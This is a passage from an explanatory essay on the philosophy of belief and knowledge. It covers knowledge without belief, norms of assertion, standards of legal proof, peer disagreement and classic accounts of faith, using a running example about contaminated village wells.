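Juliet's case needed a different explanation. Rose and Schaffer suspected that people were judging her harshly for her prejudice. They replaced her with a professor who thinks, on reflection, that it is Saturday but absent-mindedly behaves as if it were Wednesday. People then showed no clear tendency to say that the professor knew without believing.

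These results weaken the case for knowledge without belief, but they don't refute it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't assume that knowing requires believing. The answer also depends on what we count as a belief. Kate has the date stored in her memory, which is enough for belief in Rose and Schaffer's sense. But during the exam she isn't ready to rely on it and wouldn't bet much on it, so she hardly believes it by the standards of outright belief or conviction.

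David Lewis's theory gives one explanation of how Kate could still know. On his theory, people know a claim if their evidence rules out every relevant possibility in which it is false. As *Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome* explains, any possibility that a person takes seriously counts as relevant. Kate's doubts therefore give her more possibilities to rule out, which makes knowledge without belief rare but not impossible. Walter can't make knowledge easier to reach by refusing to doubt, because Lewis also counts possibilities that people *ought* to take seriously.

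Some traditional philosophers would rather deny that Kate knows the date than accept that she knows it without believing it. They then have to explain how she got the right year from her own memory without knowing it.

### Whether knowledge has degrees

People can believe something more or less strongly, but it is odd to say that they know it more or less strongly. In *Degrees of Knowledge*, McGinn argues from this that knowledge can't be a kind of belief. We have many words for degrees of belief, such as "suspect" and "convinced", and none for degrees of knowledge. McGinn thinks knowing depends on having a justified true belief but is a different state, a relation to a fact rather than to a proposition.

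The argument doesn't rule out that knowledge is just belief whose standing is high enough. An exam mark can be higher or lower, but a student who needs 40% either passes or fails. Passing doesn't come in degrees, even though it is nothing more than getting a high enough mark.

Two people can know the same thing while one is in a better epistemic position than the other. If Ruth learns about the solvent from a short notice in the newsletter, and Dora has the full laboratory results, both may know, but Dora is better placed to answer objections. She may also know that she knows, which Ruth may not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is reason to think each further step, from knowing to knowing that one knows and so on, requires a better epistemic position. This difference in position, which is separate from how sure each person feels, may be what we mean when we say that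 one person knows something better than another.

### Belief as not knowing that one doesn't know

Confidence and knowledge are still connected, and the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a precise way to express the connection. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, is concerned with belief in a strong sense, subjective certainty. His principle is:

Bp if and only if ¬K¬Kp

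Here *p* is any claim, B means "she believes that", K means "she knows that", and ¬ means "not". In words, someone strongly believes a claim exactly when she doesn't know that she doesn't know it, that is, when for all she knows, she knows it.

Walter fits the principle. He doesn't know that there is solvent in the wells, but he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he counts as strongly believing it. Ruth knows that she doesn't know whether ticket 1 lost, so she doesn't strongly believe that it did. The principle would not hold for weaker attitudes. When Ruth said, "I think there's solvent in the wells, but I'm not sure," she could tell that she didn't know, but she still thought the solvent was there.

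*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* explains how the principle follows from Stalnaker's assumptions. Stalnaker assumes that someone who strongly believes a claim also believes that she knows it. If she knew that she *didn't* know it, she would also believe that she didn't know it, and her beliefs would contradict each other, which he rules out. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. If she doesn't strongly believe the claim, she can tell that she doesn't, because Stalnaker assumes that people can always tell when they lack a belief. Since knowing requires believing, she can work out that she doesn't know the claim either.

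These assumptions suit an idealised person better than a real one. Tim cannot say what he believes about his wife, and Kate may know a date without strongly believing it. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, raise a different objection. If knowing a claim means already having evidence that guarantees it, people can be certain of something without being certain that they know it. For example, a woman may be certain that she had a measles jab as a child, and that proof of it exists somewhere, perhaps in her old medical records, without thinking that she has any proof herself. Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore distinguish what a person knows from what she could come to know.

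Even in Stalnaker's idealised system, a strong belief can be true without being knowledge. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves this with a model of three possible situations, which we can adapt to Walter. In the actual situation, the wells contain solvent. For all Walter knows, he could be in a second situation, where the wells are clean, so he doesn't know that they contain solvent. For all he knows, he could also be in a third, where the wells contain solvent and he knows it, so in the actual situation he strongly believes that they do.

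Walter is already certain and right, so more confidence can't give him knowledge. Dora could show him her laboratory report, but that would help only if he came to believe the claim because of it. If he would have ignored a negative report and kept believing the claim, he still wouldn't know it.

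## Why the difference matters when a claim is disputed

Suppose a parish council meets to decide whether to close the wells. Walter and Dora both say there is solvent in them. Both are certain and both are right, so anyone who believed either of them would stop drinking the water and be safer. But when the publican, who thinks the wells are fine, asks each of them how they know, Dora passes round her laboratory report, while Walter says that everyone remembers what the factory was like.

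### Saying that something is so

The publican's question was fair, even though neither of them had said they knew anything. People can ask it of almost anyone who makes a flat assertion, a statement without a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, speakers can't avoid the question by replying that they never claimed to know. Those who have no answer usually make a weaker claim instead, such as "Well, I think there is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed a related oddity. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" could be true of somebody but would be absurd for that person to say.

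Williamson explains these facts with the knowledge norm of assertion, the rule that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. He compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it. The rule forbids Ruth to announce that ticket 1 lost the raffle, although her credence is 0.999. It also casts doubt on what she told the neighbours after the second positive test. She was entitled to say there was solvent in the wells only if two tests were enough for her to know it.

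Many philosophers find this too strict. Lackey's *Norms of Assertion* (2007) argues that a claim need only be reasonable for the speaker to believe. By that standard Ruth did nothing wrong, and neither would Gettier's Smith if he told a friend that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. Defenders of the knowledge norm can again say that Smith had a good excuse for breaking the rule.

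Lackey also describes Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine-year-olds. Stella's faith leads her to reject evolution, but she recognises that the scientific evidence for it is overwhelming, so she tells the class that humans evolved from an earlier species. She seems to have done nothing wrong. But she doesn't believe what she says, so on the usual view she doesn't know it. Philosophers who think knowledge doesn't require belief could answer that she does know it. Lackey has more difficulty with the raffle, because she has to explain why Ruth shouldn't say that ticket 1 lost when it seems so reasonable to believe it.

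Psychologists and philosophers have tried to settle the matter by asking people what speakers should say. In an experiment Turri describes in *Evidence and Argument*, health officials botch a test and wrongly declare the water at a beach unsafe. Alicia examines the water. Some participants read that she thinks it is safe, some that she is certain, and some that she knows. As with Walter, being certain did not entitle her to speak. She is right in every version, but only those who read that she knows agreed that she should tell the other bathers.

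The result fits Lackey's norm too, because readers who learn that Alicia knows will assume she has good grounds. Turri reports a follow-up in which both groups read that the speaker had evidence, and those who read that she didn't know still disapproved. However, if someone has evidence but doesn't know, the natural explanation is that her evidence is poor.

A better test is a claim that is reasonable but false. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, told people about Bob, who has good reason to believe that Jill drives an American car and doesn't realise that she has changed to a German one. 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese agreed that Bob should say she drives an American car. In a second story, Carlos tells a traveller which gate her flight leaves from. At least 96% in each country approved if he had found the gate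 on the departures list, but at most 12% approved if he had only a hunch. Kneer concludes that speakers need good reasons for what they say, but don't need to know it, and that it doesn't even have to be true.

Turri had already criticised an earlier study of Kneer's that used the same story about Bob. In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri suggests that some people answer such questions from Bob's point of view. When participants had to choose between "should" and "should not", 93% said that Bob should make the false statement. When they had to choose between "actually should" and "only thinks he should", 22% said that he actually should. The second wording may push people toward the strict answer as much as the first pushes them toward the lenient one, so these surveys don't show which norm is right. Walter breaks both norms, since a grudge is not a good reason to believe anything about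 the water.

### Passing it on

Turri thinks that people should assert only what they know, because the point of asserting is to pass on knowledge and nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Elizabeth Fricker has a similar view of telling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* describes as letting the hearer know what the speaker already knows. If Dora tells the postman about the solvent, and he believes her because she has tested the water, he can know it without reading her report. If he takes Walter's word for it, he gets a true belief but not knowledge, and so does everyone he repeats it to. Stella is a problem for this idea too, because her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her even if she doesn't know it herself, though perhaps she passes on what the biologists know.

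Listeners also care how directly a speaker found out. In an experiment in *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure* (2026), people expected a speaker to say a claim was second-hand when the speaker's evidence was less direct than listeners would assume, but not when it was more direct. So the postman should say, "Dora tells me there's solvent in the wells."

Sometimes even knowing a claim isn't enough to justify asserting it. Lackey imagines a cancer specialist whose patient's test results arrive on her day off. A colleague has time to tell her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. She now knows the diagnosis, but she couldn't answer any questions about it, and Lackey thinks she shouldn't be the one to announce it.

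### Acting on it and closing the question

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley propose a similar rule for action, under which you should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if you know it. Suppose someone holds one of 10,000 tickets for a $5,000 prize. She reasons that her ticket will lose, so she will get nothing if she keeps it and should sell it for a penny. This is terrible reasoning, since the ticket is worth about 50 cents on average, yet her first step is 99.99% likely to be true. Hawthorne and Stanley explain the mistake by saying that she doesn't know her ticket will lose.

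Ruth seems to have broken this rule when she bought bottled water on a mere suspicion that there was solvent in the wells. Hawthorne and Stanley can say that she knew there might well be solvent, and that this was her reason. Critics reply, plausibly, that people often act sensibly on a chance without forming any belief about how big it is.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the converse rules, that if you know a claim, you may act on it and needn't inquire further. Suppose closing the wells would mean paying £200,000 for a mains supply, and Helen sensibly asks for one more test first. If knowledge always makes further inquiry unnecessary, then, surprisingly, nobody at the meeting knows that there is solvent in the wells, not even Dora, who knew it last week when only a cup of tea was at stake and has learned nothing since. Philosophers use the term "pragmatic encroachment" for the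 idea that practical stakes can affect what people know.

The evidence is mixed on whether the stakes affect ordinary judgments about knowledge. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries. The study found no effect of the stakes on whether people judged that someone with a fixed amount of evidence knew a claim, but it did find an effect on how much evidence they thought she would need to collect before she knew it.

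It seems simpler to say that Dora still knows and that the council should test again anyway. Jessica Brown gives the example of a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and is due to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. The surgeon knows which kidney is diseased, but she should still check the patient's notes before she cuts. People who know something can normally stop checking, but not when a mistake would be disastrous and checking is easy.

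### Standards of proof

Courts account for the harm mistakes can do by setting different standards of proof for different decisions. In 2004, an appeal court in Washington, DC, overturned a finding of guilt in a robbery case that depended on a single eyewitness, who had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The court did so partly because a survey had suggested that very few judges would accept an 80% probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A dissenting judge called the attempt to put numbers on the standard a search for fool's gold.

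In a later survey, which *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes, 124 American judges gave a percentage for each of six standards:

| Standard | A typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping and frisking someone | 42% |
| Probable cause | Making an arrest or a search | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Deciding an ordinary civil case | 54% |
| Substantial probability | Holding someone before trial | 55% |
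| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights over a child | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Convicting someone of a crime | 90% |

The judges agreed fairly closely about proof beyond a reasonable doubt, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7 percentage points. For reasonable suspicion it was 22.5 points, so whether a police search was lawful may depend heavily on which judge hears the case. The judges also gave probable cause almost the same probability as preponderance of the evidence, although courts have held that probable cause does not require guilt to be more likely than not.

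Two earlier surveys also put the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* connects this figure with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Judges in Washington tell jurors, without giving a number, that they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt but that the prosecution need not remove all doubt. This is close to what Silva means by being convinced without being certain.

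A case the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977 suggests that the standard of proof can't be just a percentage. In one version, the organisers of a show count 1,000 people in the seats but find that only 300 paid. They issued no tickets, so nobody in the audience can prove they paid. The organisers sue John, who was in the audience. There is a 70% chance that he didn't pay, which is well above the civil standard, but it seems wrong to find against him. The same argument would justify a verdict against everyone else in the seats, including the 300 who paid. As with the stolen phone, a verdict would seem much more acceptable if it rested on an equally fallible witness, such as a steward who saw John climb the fence.

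One explanation is that the headcount would have been just as damning if John had paid, but the steward probably wouldn't have reported seeing him on the fence. A court that relied on the headcount might be right about John, but it wouldn't know that he was a gatecrasher, just as Ruth doesn't know that ticket 1 lost. A rule that courts must know the facts would be too strict, because every wrongful conviction would break it, even if the judge and jury had done everything properly. But courts could insist on the sort of evidence that normally gives people knowledge.

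*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects to the example, arguing that real courts start with a particular act and ask who did it, rather than starting with a defendant and asking whether he did something or other. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes decide civil cases on statistics alone, because refusing can be a serious injustice to the person who was harmed. In a 1980 California case, a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug in pregnancy couldn't show which company had made it. The court allowed her to sue several manufacturers and held that each could be liable in proportion to its market share. Something similar might be fair if five local factories had all used the same solvent and nobody could tell whose was in the wells.

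### Likelihood and confidence

A percentage doesn't show how good the evidence for a claim is, so intelligence agencies and climate scientists rate that separately. For American intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. They also rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of their sources and how much they had to assume. Their guidelines tell them not to put both ratings in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. In January 2025, for example, the CIA judged that covid was more likely to have come from research than from nature. It had low confidence in that judgment.

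The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the world's governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It also rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. But in an experiment by David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell, cited in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, 556 people read "very likely" as only 65 to 75%. People understood the terms best when the numbers came with them.

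Helen could have used both scales before the first test. She put the chance of solvent at 25%, but that figure depended on her own estimate of how often people in contaminated villages have headaches. If she had reported "unlikely, with low confidence", the council would have known to get a test, whereas they might not have bothered if she had reported "unlikely, with high confidence".

### When equally informed people disagree

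Helen now shows all the evidence to Amir, a water scientist whose training and record are as good as hers. She is 0.9 confident that the solvent came from the factory. He is only 0.5 confident, because he takes the possibility of a leak from the garage more seriously. Philosophers call them epistemic peers because they have the same evidence and are equally qualified to judge it.

On the conciliatory view, each of them should move toward the other, and in the simplest version they should meet in the middle, at 0.7. If two equally good thermometers gave different readings, it would be silly to trust one just because it was yours. The friends who got different answers when they split the restaurant bill are in a similar position. David Christensen, who introduced that kind of case, adds that neither friend can dismiss the other's answer by pointing to her own calculation, since the calculation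 is what they disagree about. But if one friend's answer is absurd, such as a share larger than the whole bill, he thinks the other can reasonably keep her own.

On the steadfast view, Helen may keep her opinion if she has judged the evidence correctly. If Amir has made a mistake, it doesn't change what the laboratory found. Some defenders add that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one level of confidence, so Amir's lower figure doesn't show that either of them has made a mistake. They also point out that the conciliatory view seems to undermine itself, because many capable philosophers reject it, and anyone who accepts it should apparently become less confident of it as a result.

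The conciliatory answer is more convincing for sums, because people who have made a mistake usually can't tell. For a complicated judgment like Helen's, Thomas Kelly's middle position seems better. He thinks people should take account of both the original evidence and what their peers make of it, so Helen should lower her confidence, though not necessarily to 0.7. Dora doesn't have to compromise with Walter or the publican, since neither has looked at any evidence. A crowd of opponents shouldn't sway her much either if they all got their opinion from the same man.

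### Whether people can ignore evidence against what they know

The American philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to show that Dora needn't listen to anyone who disagrees with her. If she knows that there is solvent in the wells, then there is, so any evidence that there isn't must be misleading, and she can work this out for herself. People shouldn't let misleading evidence sway them, so it seems that she can ignore any such evidence.

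Something must be wrong with this argument, because Walter thinks he knows too and could use it to ignore any number of clean tests. In *Knowledge and Dogmatism*, Baumann explains how a sceptic could turn it around and argue that if knowledge allowed people to ignore contrary evidence, and nobody is ever allowed to do that, then nobody knows anything. Baumann answers that knowing something never entitles anyone to ignore contrary evidence, however much they know.

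Gilbert Harman introduced the puzzle in print and gave the standard solution, that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the laboratory tells Dora in a letter that its equipment may have been contaminated with the same solvent. Philosophers call such information a defeater, because it removes the support for her belief. After reading the letter, she no longer knows that there is solvent in the wells, even if there is. She therefore no longer knows that the letter is misleading, and she can't dismiss it.

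But Dora still knows before she opens the envelope. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow, 2024) explains that Harman's solution doesn't show why she shouldn't burn the letter unread, or take a pill that would stop her from ever changing her mind. One common reply is that what we know may still have a small chance of being false. Reading the letter is almost no trouble for Dora and could save her from a serious mistake.

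Salow thinks the puzzle can be solved without appealing to probabilities. The puzzle arises only if Dora believes there is solvent in the wells but also thinks the letter might give her strong evidence that there isn't. People are in that position less often than it seems. For example, someone who reads in *The Times* that Arsenal won has no reason to avoid *The Guardian*, because he expects it to report the same result. On some theories of belief, nobody can reasonably believe something while also thinking they might get strong evidence against it.

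When Dora decides whether to read the letter or burn it, she should assume that the choice makes a difference, meaning that the letter contains strong evidence against her belief that there is solvent in the wells. On that assumption, she would no longer be entitled to the belief, so she can't argue that burning the letter would protect a true belief.

### Calling a conviction knowledge, and knowledge "just a belief"

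When Walter says "I know", he is describing how sure he feels, but his neighbours will think he has found something out. They may repeat what he says, act on it, and see no need for a test. He happens to be right this time, but he would have said "I know" just as firmly if the wells had been clean, and the village might then have spent £200,000 for nothing. People can also be wrong to claim knowledge when they have good evidence, as Europeans blamelessly were when they said they knew that all swans were white.

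The publican makes the opposite mistake when he tells Dora, "That's just what you believe." She does believe it, as people normally believe what they know, but "just" implies that her grounds are no better than Walter's. He might reply that people in the village disagree, or that laboratories sometimes get things wrong. Both are true, but neither shows that Dora doesn't know. People may dispute a claim because they haven't looked at the evidence, and Dora can know something even though evidence like hers could mislead somebody. To show that she doesn't know, the publican needs a specific reason to doubt her report, such as a letter from the laboratory.

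### Four statements about the wells

Before the meeting, the council had asked villagers to write on cards what they thought about the water. Four of these show why it is risky to judge people's attitudes by the verbs they use.

| Statement | Attitude | Ground | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postman: "Everyone knows the wells are filthy." | Suspects it, and still drinks the water | Talk on his round | One clean test |
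| Ruth: "There's solvent in the wells." | Convinced, but not certain | Two positive tests | News that both bottles were dirty, or several clean tests |
| Walter: "I know there's solvent in the wells." | Certain, but doesn't know | A grudge against the factory | Nothing anyone has thought of |
| Dora: "I believe there's solvent in the wells." | Certain, and knows | The factory's own solvent in water from three wells | Good evidence that the laboratory had made a mistake |

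The postman wrote "knows" about something he only suspects, while Dora, who does know, wrote "believe". Ruth's card is the hardest to sort, because whether two positive tests give her knowledge may depend on whether the laboratories' false alarms happen purely by chance or only when somebody is careless.

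## Where Aquinas, Locke, Kant and Newman placed faith

As the meeting breaks up, the publican says that the vicar is no better than Walter, since both are certain of something they can't prove. The vicar believes that the dead will rise, and he admits that no test could show it. But unlike Walter, who says he knows about the wells, the vicar calls his belief faith and doesn't say he knows it.

Four of the best-known accounts of what the vicar is doing come from the medieval friar Thomas Aquinas, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, Kant, and the Victorian theologian John Henry Newman. All of them discuss assent, the act of accepting a claim as true, and think that people of faith assent to things they can't prove. The four disagree about what makes people assent to such things and how firmly people should do so.

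### Faith as a choice

Aquinas thought that a mind left to itself is no more inclined to affirm a claim than to deny it, so something has to move it. This could be what the person understands about the matter or the will, the power to want and choose things. In *Quaestiones disputatae de veritate*, he distinguishes five states by what moves the mind and how far. He adds suspicion in the later *Summa Theologica*.

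| State | What moves the mind | How far it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Nothing, or reasons that look equally good on both sides | It takes neither side |
| Suspicion | A slight sign | It leans to one side |
| Opinion | Reasons that fall short of settling the matter | It accepts one side but is wary of the other |
| Understanding | The claim itself, once the person grasps its terms | It assents firmly, with no need for inquiry |
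| Demonstrated knowledge | A proof from first principles | It assents firmly, and the inquiry ends |
| Faith | The will, because assenting seems good | It assents firmly, but the inquiry continues |

Aquinas uses "doubt" to mean wavering between two sides, as Ruth did when the postman and the publican contradicted each other about the wells. Someone who says "I think there's solvent in the wells, but I'm not sure" is expressing an opinion. Aquinas counts neither doubt nor opinion as assent, because he holds that assent must be firm.

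In understanding and demonstrated knowledge, assent is firm because the person can see that the claim is true. Anyone who grasps what "whole" and "part" mean sees at once that a whole is bigger than any of its parts. A geometer who proves a theorem traces it back to principles as plain as that one. This standard is much stricter than the one most philosophers now apply. Dora wouldn't meet it, because nobody can deduce what is in a well from first principles.

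In faith, according to Aquinas, the evidence isn't enough to settle whether a claim is true, so the person assents by an act of will. His everyday example is believing what a man says because it seems proper or useful to believe him. In religion, the promise of eternal life moves the will. The believer then holds the claim as firmly as if he had proved it, but he doesn't yet see that it is true, which is where the mind naturally comes to rest. He therefore keeps thinking about the claim, and thoughts against it can occur to him while his assent stays firm. A geometer, by contrast, stops reasoning once her proof has led her to assent.

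*Treatise on Faith*, a set of notes on Aquinas, places faith midway between knowledge and opinion. Faith is as firm as knowledge, but the believer sees the truth of the claim no better than someone with an opinion does. "Midway" therefore does not mean that believers are less confident than people who know.

Aquinas also distinguishes two senses of "certainty", firmness and evidentness. He thinks faith is *more* certain than knowledge in the first sense and not certain at all in the second. These senses roughly match psychological and epistemic certainty. The match isn't exact, because Aquinas says faith is firmer on account of its cause, since God, who is truth itself, causes assent more powerfully than human reason does. Walter may be just as firm as the vicar, but his firmness comes from a grudge.

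An obvious objection to the will's role in faith is that people can't make themselves believe something for a reward. If somebody offered Ruth £1,000 to believe the wells were clean, she could say she believed it, but she couldn't make herself do so. A promise of eternal life is a bigger reward, but it seems to be the same kind of reason.

Aquinas can reply that believers have reasons for their choice. They inquire into whether God really said the things they believe, and they take miracles as confirmation. Such reasons can make it sensible to believe a claim without making the claim itself evident. He compares the believer to a pupil, quoting Aristotle's remark that a learner has to believe. A physics student accepts results from her teacher before she can derive them. Once she can derive one, she knows it and no longer takes it on faith, since Aquinas holds that nobody can have both demonstrated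 knowledge of a claim and faith in it. But one person can know what another believes. He thought philosophers could prove that God exists, but that most people should accept it on faith, because the proof takes years of study, many people lack the time or ability, and philosophers often make mistakes.

The comparison with a pupil makes faith look much more reasonable, but it gives the will a smaller role. A student with a good teacher doesn't need a reward to believe what he tells her. And if she has only fairly good reason to trust him, it is hard to see why she should believe him with absolute firmness, and Locke thought she shouldn't.

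### Faith as taking God's word

Locke allowed the will much less influence over belief than Aquinas did. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, he remarks that people can choose whether to look at a field in winter, but if they look, they can't help seeing that it is white. In the same way, they can choose what to investigate but not what they find out. Aquinas would have agreed about knowledge, since he didn't think anyone chooses to accept a proof. But Locke thought that strong evidence short of proof also leaves people little freedom to believe or disbelieve. When the evidence is mixed, he thought they should weigh it and assent more or less firmly according to the result.

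The chapter *Of Probability* illustrates the difference between knowledge and assent of this kind. One man knows that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because he follows the proof. Another hears it from a mathematician he trusts and assents because such people usually tell the truth. The second man's reason for believing lies outside the claim itself, and his assent can range from full assurance down to conjecture and distrust.

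Locke gives examples of the higher degrees:

- People have assurance when every report agrees with everyone's constant experience. If all Englishmen said that it froze in England last winter, a man could doubt it almost as little as that seven and four are eleven.
- People have confidence when good witnesses report something that is usually so. Most men prefer their own advantage to the public's, so if every historian says that the emperor Tiberius did, it is extremely probable.
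- People can't help assenting when good witnesses agree about something that experience makes neither likely nor unlikely, such as that Julius Caesar won a battle against Pompey.

Cases in which witnesses conflict with one another or with experience rank below these. Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but now he was sure the man was lying. The king was wrong, but he followed Locke's advice by weighing the word of a respectable witness against all his own experience of water.

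Testimony also gets weaker each time someone passes it on. English courts accepted a certified copy of a record but not a copy of a copy. By this rule, the rumour about the wells was no better supported after half the village had repeated it. Locke also observed that the people who hold their opinions most fiercely have generally examined them least, which is true of Walter.

In this scheme, faith is assent to a claim "upon the credit of the proposer, as coming from God", as Locke puts it. It differs from other kinds of assent in who vouches for the claim. It mainly concerns things people couldn't discover for themselves, for example that some of the angels rebelled or that the dead will rise.

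Locke seems to say conflicting things about how firm faith should be. He writes that faith excludes doubt as completely as knowledge does, because God can neither deceive nor be mistaken. But he also writes that a believer's assent should be no stronger than the evidence that God really revealed the claim, and that reason must judge whether he did.

The two remarks fit together if they concern different claims. Locke thinks it is beyond doubt that whatever God reveals is true, but that it may be only probable that God revealed this particular thing. If the vicar is 90% confident that God promised to raise the dead, and would think it almost impossible for them to rise without that promise, he should be about 90% confident that they will rise. Locke similarly argues that nobody who reads about the biblical flood in scripture is as certain of it as Noah, who saw it, because a reader has to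 be sure where the book came from.

It is less clear whether Locke thought of faith as one more probable opinion. He sometimes uses "faith" loosely for any belief that falls short of knowledge. But he told Edward Stillingfleet, a bishop who feared that his definition of knowledge would weaken religion, that faith and knowledge are quite distinct acts of the mind. Weinberg, in *Locke's Natural and Religious Epistemology*, argues that Locke saw faith as a third kind of assent, distinct from knowledge and ordinary probable judgment because its evidence comes from revelation rather than people's natural faculties, though reason regulates all three. On either reading, if Aquinas's believer has merely good evidence that God has spoken, Locke would forbid him to believe more firmly than that evidence allows.

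### Faith as having grounds that are enough for oneself

Immanuel Kant agreed that nobody can prove the claims of religion, but he thought a person could have good reasons other than evidence for holding something true. His *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) sorts cases of holding something true by whether the grounds are enough for the person who holds it, and whether they are enough for everyone.

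| | Enough for the person? | Enough for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | No | No |
| Faith, or belief | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes |

German has a single word, *Glaube*, for both faith and belief. Kant uses it for a state in which people recognise that their grounds wouldn't be enough for everyone. This separates faith from what he calls persuasion, in which people mistake a private ground for a public one. He suggests testing grounds by trying them on others to see whether they have the same effect. Dora's report would convince anybody who understood it. Walter's reasons convince only people who already dislike the factory, but he thinks they should convince everybody, so he is merely persuaded. The vicar isn't making this mistake, because he doesn't think he has given the publican a proof.

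Kant's grounds for faith are practical, meaning they come from what a person is trying to do. In his simplest example, a doctor has to treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The doctor judges from the symptoms that it is consumption and acts on that, aware that a better doctor might disagree. Kant calls this pragmatic belief, and it comes in degrees. A bet can reveal how strong it is. A man who talks as if he couldn't be mistaken may be willing to stake one ducat on his opinion but not ten.

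A second kind, doctrinal belief, concerns matters that people can do nothing about. Kant said he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited, if there were any way to settle it. He also counted one kind of belief in God as doctrinal. Scientists do well to look for order and purpose in nature, and he thought this made sense only if a wise creator had arranged it. But he found this belief unstable, because people often lose it when they run into difficulties, though they always come back to it.

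Moral belief is supposed to be steadier. Kant's argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. I must obey the moral law in everything I do.
2. As far as I can see, this aim can fit together with all my other aims only if there is a God and a future life.
3. I am certain that nobody knows of any other way in which they could fit together.
4. I therefore can't help believing in God and a future life, because if I gave up this belief, I would have to give up my moral principles and would despise myself.

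People can lose their jobs, their friends and sometimes their lives for being honest, so those who do right are often unhappy in this world. If there is a just God and a life after this one, they might be happy in the end.

Kant says that nobody can boast of knowing that there is a God. He thinks he shouldn't even say "It is morally certain that there is a God", only "*I* am morally certain", because the certainty depends on his own commitment to morality. Someone without that commitment would find only suggestive arguments for God's existence.

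An obvious objection is that needing something to be true doesn't make it true. The doctor needs a diagnosis, but that doesn't mean the patient has consumption. Kant could answer that nobody can prove there is no God either, and that morality, unlike most aims, isn't optional. This is reasonable if his second step is right, but a conscientious atheist seems to be a counterexample. She keeps her promises even when it's against her interests, expects no reward, and doesn't despise herself. Kant might say that her aims don't fit together, but she could accept that and do the right thing anyway. At most, she seems to need the hope that doing right isn't pointless, and people can hope that something is true without believing it.

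### Newman's objection to degrees of assent

Newman thought Locke had misdescribed how people believe things. He argues in *Assent considered as Unconditional*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), that assent has no degrees. A person either accepts a claim without reservation or doesn't assent to it at all.

Newman begins by pointing out an inconsistency in Locke. Locke wrote that a lover of truth never holds a claim with more assurance than its proofs warrant. But he also wrote that some claims are so nearly certain that people assent to them as firmly as if they had been proved, and he seemed to see nothing wrong with this. H. H. Price, who defends Locke on most points in the lecture *Degrees of Assent*, admits that Newman is right here. Locke could say that people should *act* as though such claims were proved, but by his own rule they should withhold a little of their assent.

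Newman then argues that assenting to a claim differs from recognising reasons for it, since either can occur without the other. People keep believing things long after they have forgotten why. They sometimes lose a belief even though the arguments for it seem as good as ever. They can admit that an argument is good as far as it goes without being moved even slightly toward its conclusion. A mathematician may check every step of a long and difficult proof and still not accept the result until colleagues have confirmed it.

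People also assent without reservation to many things nobody has strictly proved. Newman's examples include that Great Britain is an island, that each of us had parents and that each of us will die. He thinks philosophers who say we should leave room for a tiny doubt about such things don't have that doubt themselves. This means the vicar isn't doing anything unusual if he assents completely to a religious claim on grounds that fall short of proof.

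On Newman's account, when Ruth thinks there is probably solvent in the wells, she assents completely to a different claim, that solvent in the wells is probable. He remarks that people can be certain of an uncertainty. He explains "strong" and "weak" faith by what accompanies the assent, such as love, fear, habit or a vivid imagination. In the Bible, both Moses and the prophet Balaam accept that God has spoken to them, but Balaam's heart is cold, so people would call his faith weak.

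Price grants that recognising reasons for a claim is different from assenting to it, but this doesn't show that assent has no degrees. Height is different from weight, and both have degrees. Forgetting one's reasons doesn't count against Locke's view either, because Locke had said that nobody can keep every proof in mind and that it is enough to remember having once examined the question properly.

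Price also argues that people plainly rely on claims to a limited extent. Someone who is fairly confident that tomorrow will be fine may fill the car with petrol and look for his field glasses, while bearing in mind that it might rain. Locke would call this having some confidence and Newman would call it having some doubt, but Price thinks they would be describing the same state. Price says that if Newman were right, people with good but inconclusive evidence would have to either hold no view or commit themselves unreasonably.

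That last charge isn't quite fair, because Newman allows people to assent fully to "It will probably be fine", which is enough to guide a decision about filling the car. His position is close to the modern view that a credence is a belief about a probability. It faces the same objection, that small children can be more or less confident of something before they have the concept of probability.

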